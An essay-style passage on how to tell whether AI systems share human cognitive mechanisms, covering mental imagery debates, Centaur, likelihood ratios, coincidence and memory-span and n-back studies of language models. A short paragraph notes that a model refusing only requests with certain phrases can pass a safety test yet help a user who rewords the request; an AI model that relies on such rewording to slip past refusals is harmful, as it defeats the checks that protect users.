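Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice of theories. A program that has to draw a board before answering every question is clumsy, for example. But he thought nobody could establish whether a representation was pictorial without decisive physiological evidence.

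Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that a reversible translation relates the states of rival theories. For example, an image might show that the knight stands slightly off-centre on its square, while the list records only the square. Nobody could then recover the full image from the list, and a question about the knight's exact position would distinguish the two programs. Hayes-Roth is right that Anderson's argument covers fewer theories than it seems to. But it still applies wherever such a translation exists, and a theorist can often add the missing information to the list.

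In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, people memorised a map of an island and then imagined moving their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a picture in their heads. Pylyshyn, who believed that people use abstract statements instead, thought a model should do more than give the right answers. He asked what happens when people's beliefs about a task change.

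Pylyshyn suggested that people might instead be using their knowledge that it takes longer to look across a greater distance. When he and Liam Bannon asked people to imagine a light going out in one place and coming on in another, distance no longer affected how long they took. This counts against the theory that a mental picture has to be scanned at a fixed speed whatever people believe about the task. It doesn't show that people have no mental pictures, since they may have skipped the scanning.

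Researchers can also change the memory load or the materials. Sternberg mentions that giving people extra, irrelevant items to remember didn't change the relationship between response time and list length. The 38 milliseconds therefore seem to reflect the search and not merely the effort of holding more in memory.

None of these experiments identifies a mechanism by itself, but together their results are harder for a rival theory to explain, because it has to predict how the results change as well as the original result. A theorist can still make almost any model fit by adding an adjustable parameter for each new finding. The evidence is much stronger if the theorist fixed the model's details beforehand and the result would have been unlikely under other mechanisms.

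The physiological evidence that Anderson thought decisive is easier to get for AI systems than for people. If researchers have a language model's parameters, they can record every calculation inside it and change parts of it to see what happens, although they often struggle to interpret the results. They can't do anything comparable with a human brain. Even if they understood the model completely, they couldn't determine whether it works like a person without also knowing how the person works.

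### Predicting people without explaining them

A model called Centaur has revived this dispute. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task, and its creators presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

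Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the dataset but object that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanism. They point out that theories of human cognition rule out some results. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones, but Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn this pattern as easily as the real one if it appeared in the data. A method that can fit real and invented human behavior equally well doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

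This objection is a convincing reason not to treat Centaur's predictions as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the trained model works differently from people. Training on human choices could have produced some human-like steps, but researchers would have to look for those steps inside the model or test the model under new conditions.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's fit with other systems on the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward and can do better by learning how the first choice affects the second. Language models without special training on this task, which received only a description of its structure, predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Some of the differences weren't statistically significant, which doesn't by itself show that the fits were equal. But a close fit is possible without Centaur's training,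 so Centaur's fit is poor evidence that the training produced a human mechanism.

### When sameness of function is enough

Some philosophers would reply that mechanism is not what matters. *Functionalism* is the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Fodor was an early proponent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. Hilary Putnam, who introduced the view, argued that a human and an octopus could both be in pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, an idea called *multiple realisability*. If it is true of pain, it could also be true of memory or reasoning in a computer.

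But functionalism in this form requires more than matching answers. Da Pelo and colleagues note that Putnam def​ines a mental state's role by its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs. A person who remembers a phone number can be unsure of it, or notice that it resembles another number. A program that copies the digits from a page has no states that play these roles, even if it never makes a mistake. So a functionalist can disregard differences in physical parts, but not every difference in how a system is organised. Only a more radical version of functionalism treats matching inputs and outputs as sufficient.

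A system can do the work even if its mechanism is radically different from a human's. A client has no reason to care whether a translator thinks in pictures, as long as the translation is accurate under the conditions in which the client will use it. Scores can also be comparable without a shared mechanism, so Google DeepMind's framework can compare AI systems with people while taking no position on how the systems work.

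The ability claim is harder to judge. Any method that adds every pair of numbers correctly is good enough, but a test covers only some pairs, so an evaluator needs a reason to expect correct answers on the rest. Knowing that the system uses a general procedure for addition would be an excellent reason.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. A developer who sees a model give dangerous help can act without knowing how the model works. Inferring safety from good behaviour on a test is riskier, because a model that has learned to refuse only requests containing certain phrases will pass a test that uses those phrases, then help a user who words the request differently.

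The functionalist reply fails if the aim is to explain people. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying a jet engine doesn't explain how a bird flaps its wings. The two memory searches with the same slope are equally useful for predicting how long an answer takes, but a psychologist wants to know which one people use. At most one can describe what a given person does on a given trial.

Two systems that function the same way on a test may also behave differently outside it. Suppose two computers are each downloading six files of equal size, and the connection fails halfway through. The computer that downloads them one at a time has three complete files, while the one that downloads them together has six halves, which may all be useless. A functionalist could fairly answer that the computers were never functionally the same, and that a test with an interruption would have revealed this.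 But evaluators can't test every situation, and someone who knows how each computer downloads its files can predict the difference without running that test.

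## When a match is evidence of a shared mechanism and when it is coincidence

A match with a human number supports a shared mechanism to the degree that the match would have been improbable otherwise. Evaluators can express this as a *likelihood ratio*:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different mechanism})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the match if the system works as people do, divided by its probability if the system works in some other way. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, as with Townsend's two memory searches, which predict the same slope. The second probability is usually harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to think of the other ways a system could have reached the number.

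### What counts as a coincidence

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. They decided against calling every rare event a coincidence because that would include too much.

*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) adds that a rare event suggests something other than chance only if another explanation would make it more likely. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, and the same chance of producing any other specific sequence of ten flips. Only the ten heads make people suspicious, because a two-headed coin would always produce them.

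"From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries" defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to people's current theory, but not necessarily enough for them to accept it, because the alternative was improbable to begin with. Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads. After five heads in a row, the odds are still about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair. After ten, they are roughly even, which is reason enough to check the coin's other side.

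People often misjudge how likely chance is to produce a pattern. Towards the end of the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. The actuary R. D. Clarke divided part of south London into small squares, counted how many of 537 bombs had fallen in each, and found that the counts fitted a random pattern. But the cluster of cholera deaths that the physician John Snow noticed around a Soho water pump in 1854 was a real clue to how the disease spread.

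A language model may give a human-like number because it learned from human writing. The two numbers are then causally connected, so the match is not a coincidence in Diaconis and Mosteller's sense, but it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism either, because the model may have produced its number in a different way.

### Other sources of a match

The environment can force a system towards the human value. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how the chance of a word appearing in a newspaper headline depended on the number of days since it last appeared. They did the same for words in parents' speech to children and for the senders of Anderson's email. In each case, the chance of reappearance fell along a curve much like the one for human forgetting.

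Anderson had developed a Bayesian model of memory the year before, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In this model, an efficient memory keeps ready the information that will probably be needed soon, so its forgetting should follow the pattern of the environment. The same would be true of a program that decides which web pages to keep on a fast server. If the program's forgetting curve looked human, that might only mean that the program and people had solved the same problem.

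A model can also match people because it was trained on human output. When people choose a number between 1 and 10, they pick seven more often than any other. A language model trained on their writing may also favour seven without sharing the mechanism that leads people to pick it.

Designers can also choose the value directly. A company might add a delay of a second or two before its chatbot replies, because instant answers seem unnatural. The chatbot's response time would then match a person's, but only because an engineer set the delay.

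A match can be a coincidence when the test allows few possible results. If a digit-span test uses only lists of four to nine digits, there are six possible spans, and half of them are within one digit of the typical human span of seven. A system whose span was picked at random from those six would have an even chance of looking human.

Finally, some matches are due to chance, and they become more likely as evaluators make more comparisons. Diaconis and Mosteller called this the law of truly large numbers. As Nautilus explains it, even extremely unlikely events become probable with enough opportunities. Suppose a system has a 6% chance of matching people on any one measurement. If an evaluator makes 20 unrelated comparisons, the chance of at least one match is:

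$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 0.71$$

A report should list all 20 comparisons, because a match reported alone looks far more impressive than it is.

In the 1956 article that made the number seven famous, George Miller observed that people can recall about seven items and can also tell apart about seven tones of different pitch. The limit on recall depends mainly on the number of items, while the limit on telling tones apart depends on the amount of information. Miller suggested that the recurring seven was probably a coincidence, as *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) recounts. A person and a machine can likewise have the same limit for different reasons.

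### A memory limit set by a dial

A machine could store digits in a row of slots, with a dial that sets how many slots it can use. With the dial at 50, it would repeat lists of up to 50 digits and miss a target of seven. With the dial at seven, it would pass, but it would still write digits into the slots and read them out the same way. The pass therefore wouldn't show that the machine has a human mechanism.

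Similarly, a failure to match does not rule out a shared mechanism. A program that followed every step of human memory would still miss the target if its designer had given it room for 50 digits.

Researchers already use models with an adjustable setting of this kind. In a commentary on Cowan's article, Peter Lane, Fernand Gobet and Peter Cheng describe CHREST, a computer model of how chess players remember positions. CHREST recognises familiar groups of pieces on the board, called chunks, and reconstructs the position from the chunks in its short-term memory. The researchers can vary how many chunks this memory holds, and the model matches human players best when the limit is three or four.

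That number alone is poor evidence that people remember positions as CHREST does, because the researchers chose it for its fit. The same setting also works for players of different strengths, which is stronger evidence. In the model, stronger players do better because they have learned larger chunks, and chess masters typically recall chunks twice the size of an average club player's. If each skill level needed its own setting, CHREST would explain much less.

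### How much one match is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a hypothetical system shares the mechanism of human short-term memory, and an 80% chance that a system with this mechanism would have a span of six to eight digits. (Many real language models can repeat much longer lists.) How strongly a match supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely the evaluator thinks a system with some other mechanism would be to have a span in the same range.

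One possibility is that its span could be almost anything from 1 to 1,000. The evaluator might treat spans of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 as equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. The probability of a span that rounds to six, seven or eight is:

$$\frac{\ln(8.5/5.5)}{\ln(1000)} \approx 0.063$$

The likelihood ratio is about 13, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a shared mechanism:

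$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.063} \approx 0.585$$

A single match has raised the probability from 10% to nearly 60%. But suppose the alternative is a system that imitates human data, and would therefore land between six and eight with probability 0.7:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 0.113$$

The same score on the same test now raises the probability by only about one percentage point.

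The calculation also applies to the machine with the dial. The figure of 0.8 is based on the assumption that a human-like mechanism would usually come with a human-like limit. If a designer could give that mechanism any capacity from 1 to 1,000 just as easily, the probability of a match would be 0.063 with or without the mechanism. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the evaluator's estimate would still be 10% after the test.

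An evaluator may not know whether a system with a different mechanism imitates human data or could have any span. If half of such systems are imitators, the match raises the probability of a shared mechanism to about 19%. If only a fifth are, the probability rises to about 32%, still far below the 58.5% that the evaluator would calculate by ignoring imitation. Evaluators can't safely ignore imitation when testing a language model, because developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing.

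### Risky predictions and easy fits

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory deserves credit for predictions that would probably have failed if the theory were false. A weather theory that predicts rain at some time in April earns little credit when it rains. It earns more if it correctly predicts which days it will rain, and much more if it also correctly predicts how many millimetres will fall each day. Meehl called this kind of success a "damn strange coincidence", a phrase he took from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

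Whether a prediction is risky depends on the range of values that seemed plausible beforehand, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*, a German word for room or scope. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains an index that he proposed in 1990:

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{\text{deviation}}{\text{range}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{range}}\right)$$

The deviation is how far the result falls outside the predicted interval, and the tolerance is the width of that interval. A test with lists of four to nine digits has a range of 5. A theory that predicts a span of six to eight has a tolerance of 2, so it scores 0.6 if the prediction is correct. If the span is nine, the prediction is wrong but the theory still scores 0.48, which is only slightly lower.

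If spans could run from 1 to 1,000, a correct prediction would score 0.998. That score reflects the greater risk, but the index is too crude to use alone. A span of 50 would score 0.96, because missing by 42 digits is a small error relative to that range. The machine with its dial set to seven would score 0.998, because the formula does not include how the system reached the number.

Another commentary on Cowan's article contains a riskier prediction about human memory. It discusses a theory in which each remembered item occupies one cycle of a fast brain rhythm, and people can hold as many items as there are fast cycles in one slow cycle. Researchers recorded the slow rhythm at seven to eight cycles per second while people did Sternberg's memory task. Using that speed and a fast-rhythm speed estimated from response times, the theory gives a limit of about five or six items.

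The researchers obtained that number without measuring how many items anyone could recall, so it could easily have been 2 or 20. But when others recorded the fast activity directly, its frequency varied from 24 to 60 cycles per second. With a slow rhythm of 7.5 cycles per second, that range would allow anything from about three to eight items, which covers most of the limits that psychologists have proposed. The theory may be right, but it won't make a prediction that could easily turn out wrong until researchers can measure the fast rhythm more precisely.

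Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000), argue that a close fit between a theory and data means little until the reader also knows how flexible the theory is, how precise the data are, and whether the results could plausibly have turned out differently. A theory of memory with an adjustable capacity can fit any span, including seven. A measured span of "somewhere between 3 and 20" is compatible with nearly every theory. On a test with only six possible scores, the results had little room to turn out differently.

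Roberts and Pashler also write that no theory supported mainly by good fits seems to have led to demonstrable progress. Their argument doesn't depend on this sweeping claim about the history of psychology.

The number of adjustable parameters in a theory isn't a reliable measure of its flexibility. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues point out that the form of a model also matters, and that a good fit is probably misleading when the model tends to fit many possible patterns. For example, a wave whose only adjustable parameter is its frequency can pass close to almost any small set of points between its highest and lowest values, if the frequency can be set high enough.

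### When several matches add up

Several matches can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. For example, at the start of the twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that atoms and molecules existed, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared 13 ways of estimating Avogadro's number. This is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water.

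One method used radioactivity. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion helium atoms a second, which researchers could count individually. Over a year, the same gram produces about 39 cubic millimetres of helium. The standard amount of gas occupies 22.4 million cubic millimetres, so the number of atoms in it is:

$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{10} \times 86{,}400 \times 365}{39} \times 2.24 \times 10^{7} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{23}$$

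Perrin's own best-known method used a microscope, not radioactivity. He counted tiny grains at different heights in a liquid and got about $6.8 \times 10^{23}$. Other estimates came from the blueness of the sky and the light from hot objects. All 13 estimates were between $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ and $7.5 \times 10^{23}$. Their average was about 10% above the modern value, but such different methods would have been very unlikely to agree this closely if molecules did not exist.

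Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, identifies two kinds of independence behind this argument. The methods relied on different theories, so a mistake in one theory would not have affected them all. The researchers had also mostly worked without knowing one another's results, so they couldn't have adjusted their numbers to agree. Coko compares the researchers to uncoached witnesses who tell the same story.

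Perrin also had to deal with a conflicting result from Victor Henri, who in 1908 filmed grains moving in a liquid and found that Albert Einstein's formula for their movement didn't fit. Perrin at first suspected the formula was wrong. He and his students then measured the movement of grains whose size they knew exactly, and the results agreed with both the formula and his earlier estimate.

Philosophers still disagree about what kind of argument this was. According to Mayo (1986), Nancy Cartwright holds that Perrin inferred a cause rather than simply choosing the best explanation, and that scientists can test causal claims with controlled experiments. If she is right, agreement between numbers is most useful when researchers can also manipulate the supposed cause and see whether the numbers change.

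Human-like numbers from a language model usually lack both kinds of independence. Suppose a model matches humans in its memory span, its forgetting curve and its preference for the number seven. These matches may not be three separate pieces of evidence for a shared mechanism, because the model could have learned all three from the same body of text, including psychology papers that report the human results.

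The difference is large even in a simple calculation. The table shows the probability of a shared mechanism after one match and after three, starting from 10% and using the earlier probabilities for every match.

| What systems with other mechanisms do | One match | Three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Could give almost any value | 59% | 99.6% |
| Imitate human data | 11% | 14% |
| Half of them do each | 19% | 25% |

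In the last row, three matches practically rule out the systems that could give any value, but not the imitators. More matches of the same kind would do little to rule those out.

An evaluator could make imitation a less likely explanation for a match by using a human value that hadn't been measured when the developer trained the model. This is a practical answer to an old dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that predicting a surprising result gives a theory special support, because such a success couldn't happen by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that these successes impress only the ignorant.

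The date of an experiment matters if its result could have been in the model's training data, though Mill had a point that the date itself doesn't change what the result implies. If psychologists invent a new task and measure people on it after the model's training has ended, a model that gives the same unusual number can't have copied it from a paper. But the model might still have learned a general pattern of human behaviour that extends to the new task, so the evaluator can't rule out imitation altogether.

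### A chimpanzee that remembers five numbers

A match between humans and another animal is more likely to reflect a shared mechanism to begin with. In their commentary on Cowan, Nobuyuki Kawai and Tetsuro Matsuzawa describe tests of a chimpanzee, Ai, who had learned the order of the numerals 0 to 9. Several numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and Ai had to touch them in ascending order. As soon as she touched the lowest, white squares covered the rest, so she had to remember where each one was.

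Ai got more than 95% of the sequences right with four numerals, 65% with five and about 30% with six. By chance she would have got about 17%, 4% and 0.8%. Since she could see all the numerals until her first touch, a sequence of five arguably tests memory for only four. Like the five human adults who did the task, she paused longest before the first touch, which suggests that she planned the sequence in advance. She skipped a single numeral in 84.1% of her errors, and the people did so in 84.5% of theirs. Kawai and Matsuzawa concluded that the two species may share memory mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor.

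This conclusion is more plausible for a chimpanzee than for a program with the same results, mainly because people and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor and similar brains, which makes a shared mechanism likely even before the test. Suppose Ai's results were four times as likely with a shared mechanism as without one. They would raise a prior probability of 80% to 94%, but a prior of 10% to only 31%. Some alternative explanations are also weaker for Ai, since she hadn't learned from human writing and nobody had set the capacity of her memory.

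The task could still explain part of the resemblance. Skipping one numeral is an easy mistake for anything that works through a sequence in order, so the similar error rates may be weaker evidence than they seem. Ai was also only one animal, with more than 20 years of experience in experiments. She was faster than the people, taking 0.72 seconds on average to make the first touch in a sequence of five, compared with their 1.43 seconds. An evaluator who treated the human time as a target would have failed her, even though a faster response is compatible with a similar memory.

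### Are the probabilities arbitrary?

An obvious objection to all these calculations is that somebody made up the probabilities. Nobody has measured how often AI systems share a mechanism with people, so a prior of 10% is a guess, and a different guess gives a different answer:

| Prior probability of a shared mechanism | After a match, if other systems could give almost any span | After a match, if other systems imitate people |
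|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 11% |
| 30% | 84% | 33% |
| 50% | 93% | 53% |

If the prior probability of a shared mechanism is 1%, the match is a coincidence by Griffiths and Tenenbaum's definition, even in the more favourable case. It supports a shared mechanism, but not strongly enough to make one likely.

The assumptions about other systems are just as uncertain. With a prior of 10%, the result is 59% if their spans run from 1 to 1,000, 38% if they run from 1 to 20, and 74% if they run from 1 to a million. It rises to 97% if every whole number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Because the 59% depends so heavily on these assumptions, evaluators should not present it as a finding.

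For every prior in the table, a match is stronger evidence when other systems could have given almost any value than when they imitate people. This order is much more stable than the figures. With a prior of 10%, the four assumptions about the spread of spans give results from 38% to 97%, all far above the 11% for imitation. The order would change only if the spread were very narrow. If a test had four equally likely scores, from six to nine, a system would have a 75% chance of scoring from six to eight without imitating anyone, and a match would be even weaker evidence than in the imitation case.

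Evaluators can also replace some of the guesses with measurements. They could give the test to 100 programs known to work differently from people and count how many score between six and eight. That fraction would estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, at least for programs of those kinds. The evaluators could then publish the ratio and let readers apply their own priors.

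## Memory span in people and language models

Psychologists have measured people's memory span for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have given language models many of the same tests. Models matched the human value in some tests and differed widely from it in others. Several teams repeated the tests with different models, instructions and materials, so it is possible to check which matches recurred.

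### Seven, four and the conditions behind them

George Miller counted what people remember in *chunks*, or groups of items that a person treats as one. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), he argued that people can remember more by organising material into chunks. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA. Someone who sees 11 unrelated letters will probably forget some of them, but someone who recognises AWOL, NASA and MIA has only three things to remember.

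With enough practice, chunking can raise a person's span far above seven. In the late 1970s K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student, known as S.F., for about 230 hours. His digit span rose from seven to about 80, largely because he was a keen runner and learned to treat groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his span was about six.

Rehearsal, or silently repeating the items, also raises the number. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, information in short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds, but people can extend this indefinitely by rehearsing. Cowan concluded that Miller had meant seven as "a rough estimate and a rhetorical device". He put the real limit at three to five chunks in experiments that meet certain conditions, such as preventing people from rehearsing or forming larger chunks.

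*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* recounts how Zhijian Chen and Cowan later obtained three different limits from lists of words. When people had to recall the words in exact order, they did equally well with eight single words and with four pairs they had already learned, which suggests a limit of eight words. Under more lenient scoring, they did equally well with six single words and six learned pairs, so the limit seemed to be six chunks, even if these contained 12 words. When the researchers prevented rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks.

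Memory span also varies from person to person. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* describes an early study in which seven participants had digit spans ranging from 6 to 14.

Psychologists still disagree about what is limited in working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts two theories. In one, memory has about four slots, and items that don't get a slot are lost. In the other, people can store any number of items, but the items share a limited resource, so each additional item makes the rest less precise. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) proposes that people mainly lose the connections between items and their places. In his experiments, people who chose the wrong word usually chose another word from the current list, and very rarely one that hadn't been in it.

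*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a theory with a limit of four units and one with a limit of seven. It considers whether the limit of seven is higher because it counts the mental operations a person has to keep active as well as the items. An evaluator who sets a threshold of seven digits is therefore using the result of one task, in which people could rehearse and had to recall digits in order. With other material or rules, the same people's results might have led to a threshold of three or eight.

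### ChatGPT and the n-back task

In the *n-back* task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant reports whether each letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. If the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match in the 2-back version. The participant has to keep adding new letters to memory and dropping old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use a harder version, with two streams at once, for one of their AGI cut-offs.

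Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, a study first posted in 2023, gave this task to GPT-3.5. For each *n* from 1 to 3, the model worked through 50 sequences of 24 letters, eight of which were matches. The researchers measured how well it distinguished matches from other letters:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of other letters that it wrongly called matches. The function $z$ converts each rate into a position on a normal distribution. A model that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. A model with a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31% has a $d'$ of about 1.

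Gong and colleagues treated the level at which $d'$ fell to about 1 as the model's working memory capacity. GPT-3.5 reached this point at *n* = 3 in the basic version of the task, and also when it received feedback or explained its reasoning. Human performance typically drops sharply at *n* = 3 too. The researchers called the resemblance striking and suggested that ChatGPT's low-level memory mechanisms might be similar to people's in some respects.

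The match was less surprising than it looked, because the researchers stopped at *n* = 3. Any model whose score declined steadily and reached the cut-off by the end of the test would have had a capacity of three. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 1 themselves, and a stricter one would have given a lower capacity. Even in 2023, three was not the limit of language models in general. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 in the same study, though the cost kept the researchers from testing it beyond *n* = 3.

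It was also unclear what GPT-3.5 could have forgotten, since all 24 letters stayed in the text it was processing.

### Did the models understand the task?

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing a different task from the one they were given. They used the same letter sequences but changed the answer format so that the model had to name the current letter and the letter *n* steps back, then call them identical or different. A wrong answer showed which letter the model had used instead. Each test began with a worked example of 24 letters.

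The table shows how often three of the eight models named the correct earlier letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Qwen 1.5 14B had to name the letter two or three steps back, it nearly always named the previous letter, which is the correct answer in the 1-back task. A psychologist would conclude that a person who made these errors had misunderstood the instructions. Hu and Lewis then gave the model short practice sequences and corrected it after each attempt, but it never got two in a row right in ten attempts.

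Models in the middle group made a different mistake. Gemma 2 27B, which did about as well as GPT-3.5, favoured the correct letter at the start of a 2-back sequence, but about halfway through it began to favour the previous letter. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced some of the model's earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more of these answers in its history, the more strongly it continued with 1-back, so its own errors had apparently led it to switch to the wrong task.

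These confusions are examples of the obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn evaluators not to overlook. Keeping the instructions in mind does seem to be part of working memory too, as a defender of the original interpretation could reply, but losing track of them doesn't show that a model can hold only three letters.

Llama 3.1 70B still did well at much higher values of *n*. At 10-back, it named the correct letter 57% of the time, or 72% if it first saw examples of all the easier versions. Without those examples, its judgements of "identical" or "different" were 72% correct, which is less impressive because always answering "different" would have scored 67%. With the examples, they were 85% correct.

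Hu and Lewis argue only that misunderstanding the task explains at least part of the models' poor scores. Performance still fell as *n* rose, so their results don't rule out memory limits. But the best model's performance didn't drop suddenly at *n* = 3, and changing the answer format could move the limit. When the researchers had models list all the recent letters before answering, even the weakest model improved greatly. People wouldn't have time to do this between letters, so model scores on that version can't be fairly compared with human scores.

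### A possible cause in the attention mechanism

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked inside much smaller models for the cause of the decline. Most language models are transformers, which use *attention* to determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next step. For each letter, an attention head assigns weights to that letter and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. A model doing 3-back should learn to put most of the weight on the letter three steps earlier.

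The researchers trained simple transformers from scratch, 50 for each value of *n*. Each had one layer and one attention head. They measured how widely the weights were spread using entropy, which for a single letter is:

$$H = -\sum_{j} a_j \ln a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on letter $j$. The entropy is 0 if all the weight is on one letter and $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, if eight letters share it equally. Gong and Zhang added up the entropy for all 24 letters and found that the total rose with *n* while accuracy fell. They concluded that the model's attention became too dispersed to pick out the right letter.

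This would be a parallel with people, because some psychologists think human working memory is limited by attention rather than storage space. But the experiment shows only a correlation, since the researchers didn't concentrate the weights artificially to see whether accuracy recovered. Most of the slightly larger transformers, with two layers or more attention heads, scored over 95% on every version up to 3-back, with only small declines as *n* rose. Gong and Zhang warn against directly comparing their simple models with large language models.

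The large models that Hu and Lewis examined also don't fit the explanation neatly. In Qwen 2 72B, the most focused attention head put an average of 72% of its weight on the correct letter in 2-back, compared with 39% in the weaker Qwen 1.5 14B. The attention theory predicts this difference, but in Llama 3.1 70B, which did better than either, no head averaged more than 9%. A large model can evidently do the task without any single head focusing on the correct letter, perhaps by combining information from many heads.

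The attention study therefore supports a weaker version of the original idea. A transformer can do worse at n-back as *n* rises even though every letter is still available, but this mechanism does not fix the limit at three.

### Digit span gives a different answer

If GPT-3.5's score of three had reflected a general human-like memory, models should also have scored like people on other memory tests. de Langis and colleagues gave six open models, released in 2024, digit-span tests in which the digits must be repeated either in order (forward) or in reverse (backward). People average about seven digits forward and five backward, while most of the models reached more than 50 forward and 11 to 20 backward.

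Reversing the list shortened the human span by about 30% and the models' spans by more than half.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, added n-back and two tests that combine memory with another task. In *operation span*, the participant checks whether equations are correct while remembering a series of numbers. *Reading span* replaces the equations with sentences and the numbers with words. The human figures in the table are rough estimates from other studies.

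| Test | People, accuracy | Range of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1-back | 98% | 76–99% |
| 2-back | 91% | 68–89% |
| 3-back | 75% | 67–85% |
| Operation span | 53% | 92–99% |
| Reading span | 48% | 66–98% |
| 15 digits backward | About 0% | 0–83% |
| 50 digits forward | About 0% | 99–100% |

All of these test memory over short periods, and psychologists use most of them to measure working memory. An evaluator would conclude that the models were close to people if they gave only the 3-back test, and far beyond people if they gave only the forward digit-span test. de Langis and colleagues point out that n-back is often not the most representative test of working memory even in people, so there is little reason to prefer the humanlike 3-back result.

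A long span also seems to be a weaker sign of other abilities in a model than in a person. People with greater working memory capacity tend to do better on other tests of mental control, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Despite their very long digit spans, the models sorted between 12% and 52% of the cards correctly, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with 77% for healthy adults.

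Even the n-back match depended on the procedure. Llama 3.1 70B got 82% of its 3-back answers right in this study, but it named the correct letter 93% of the time for Hu and Lewis, who gave it a worked example and a more explicit answer format. Naming the letter should be harder than giving a yes or no, so the improvement probably came from the instructions. (de Langis and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have lowered its score.)

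By 2026, language models' performance on memory tasks no longer matched people's. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, including n-back and both digit span tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models scored close to perfect on all ten.

### Centaur and lists of 256 digits

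Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in 160 experiments, is a more ambitious attempt to match human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) added new parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, amounting to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only these to predict what participants would choose next. In each experiment, they kept back the data from 10% of the participants for testing.

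They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people actually made. A score $S$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-S}$:

$$e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$$

Centaur scored 0.44, so it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64%. The table converts the other published scores in the same way, including those of psychologists' specialised models.

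| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

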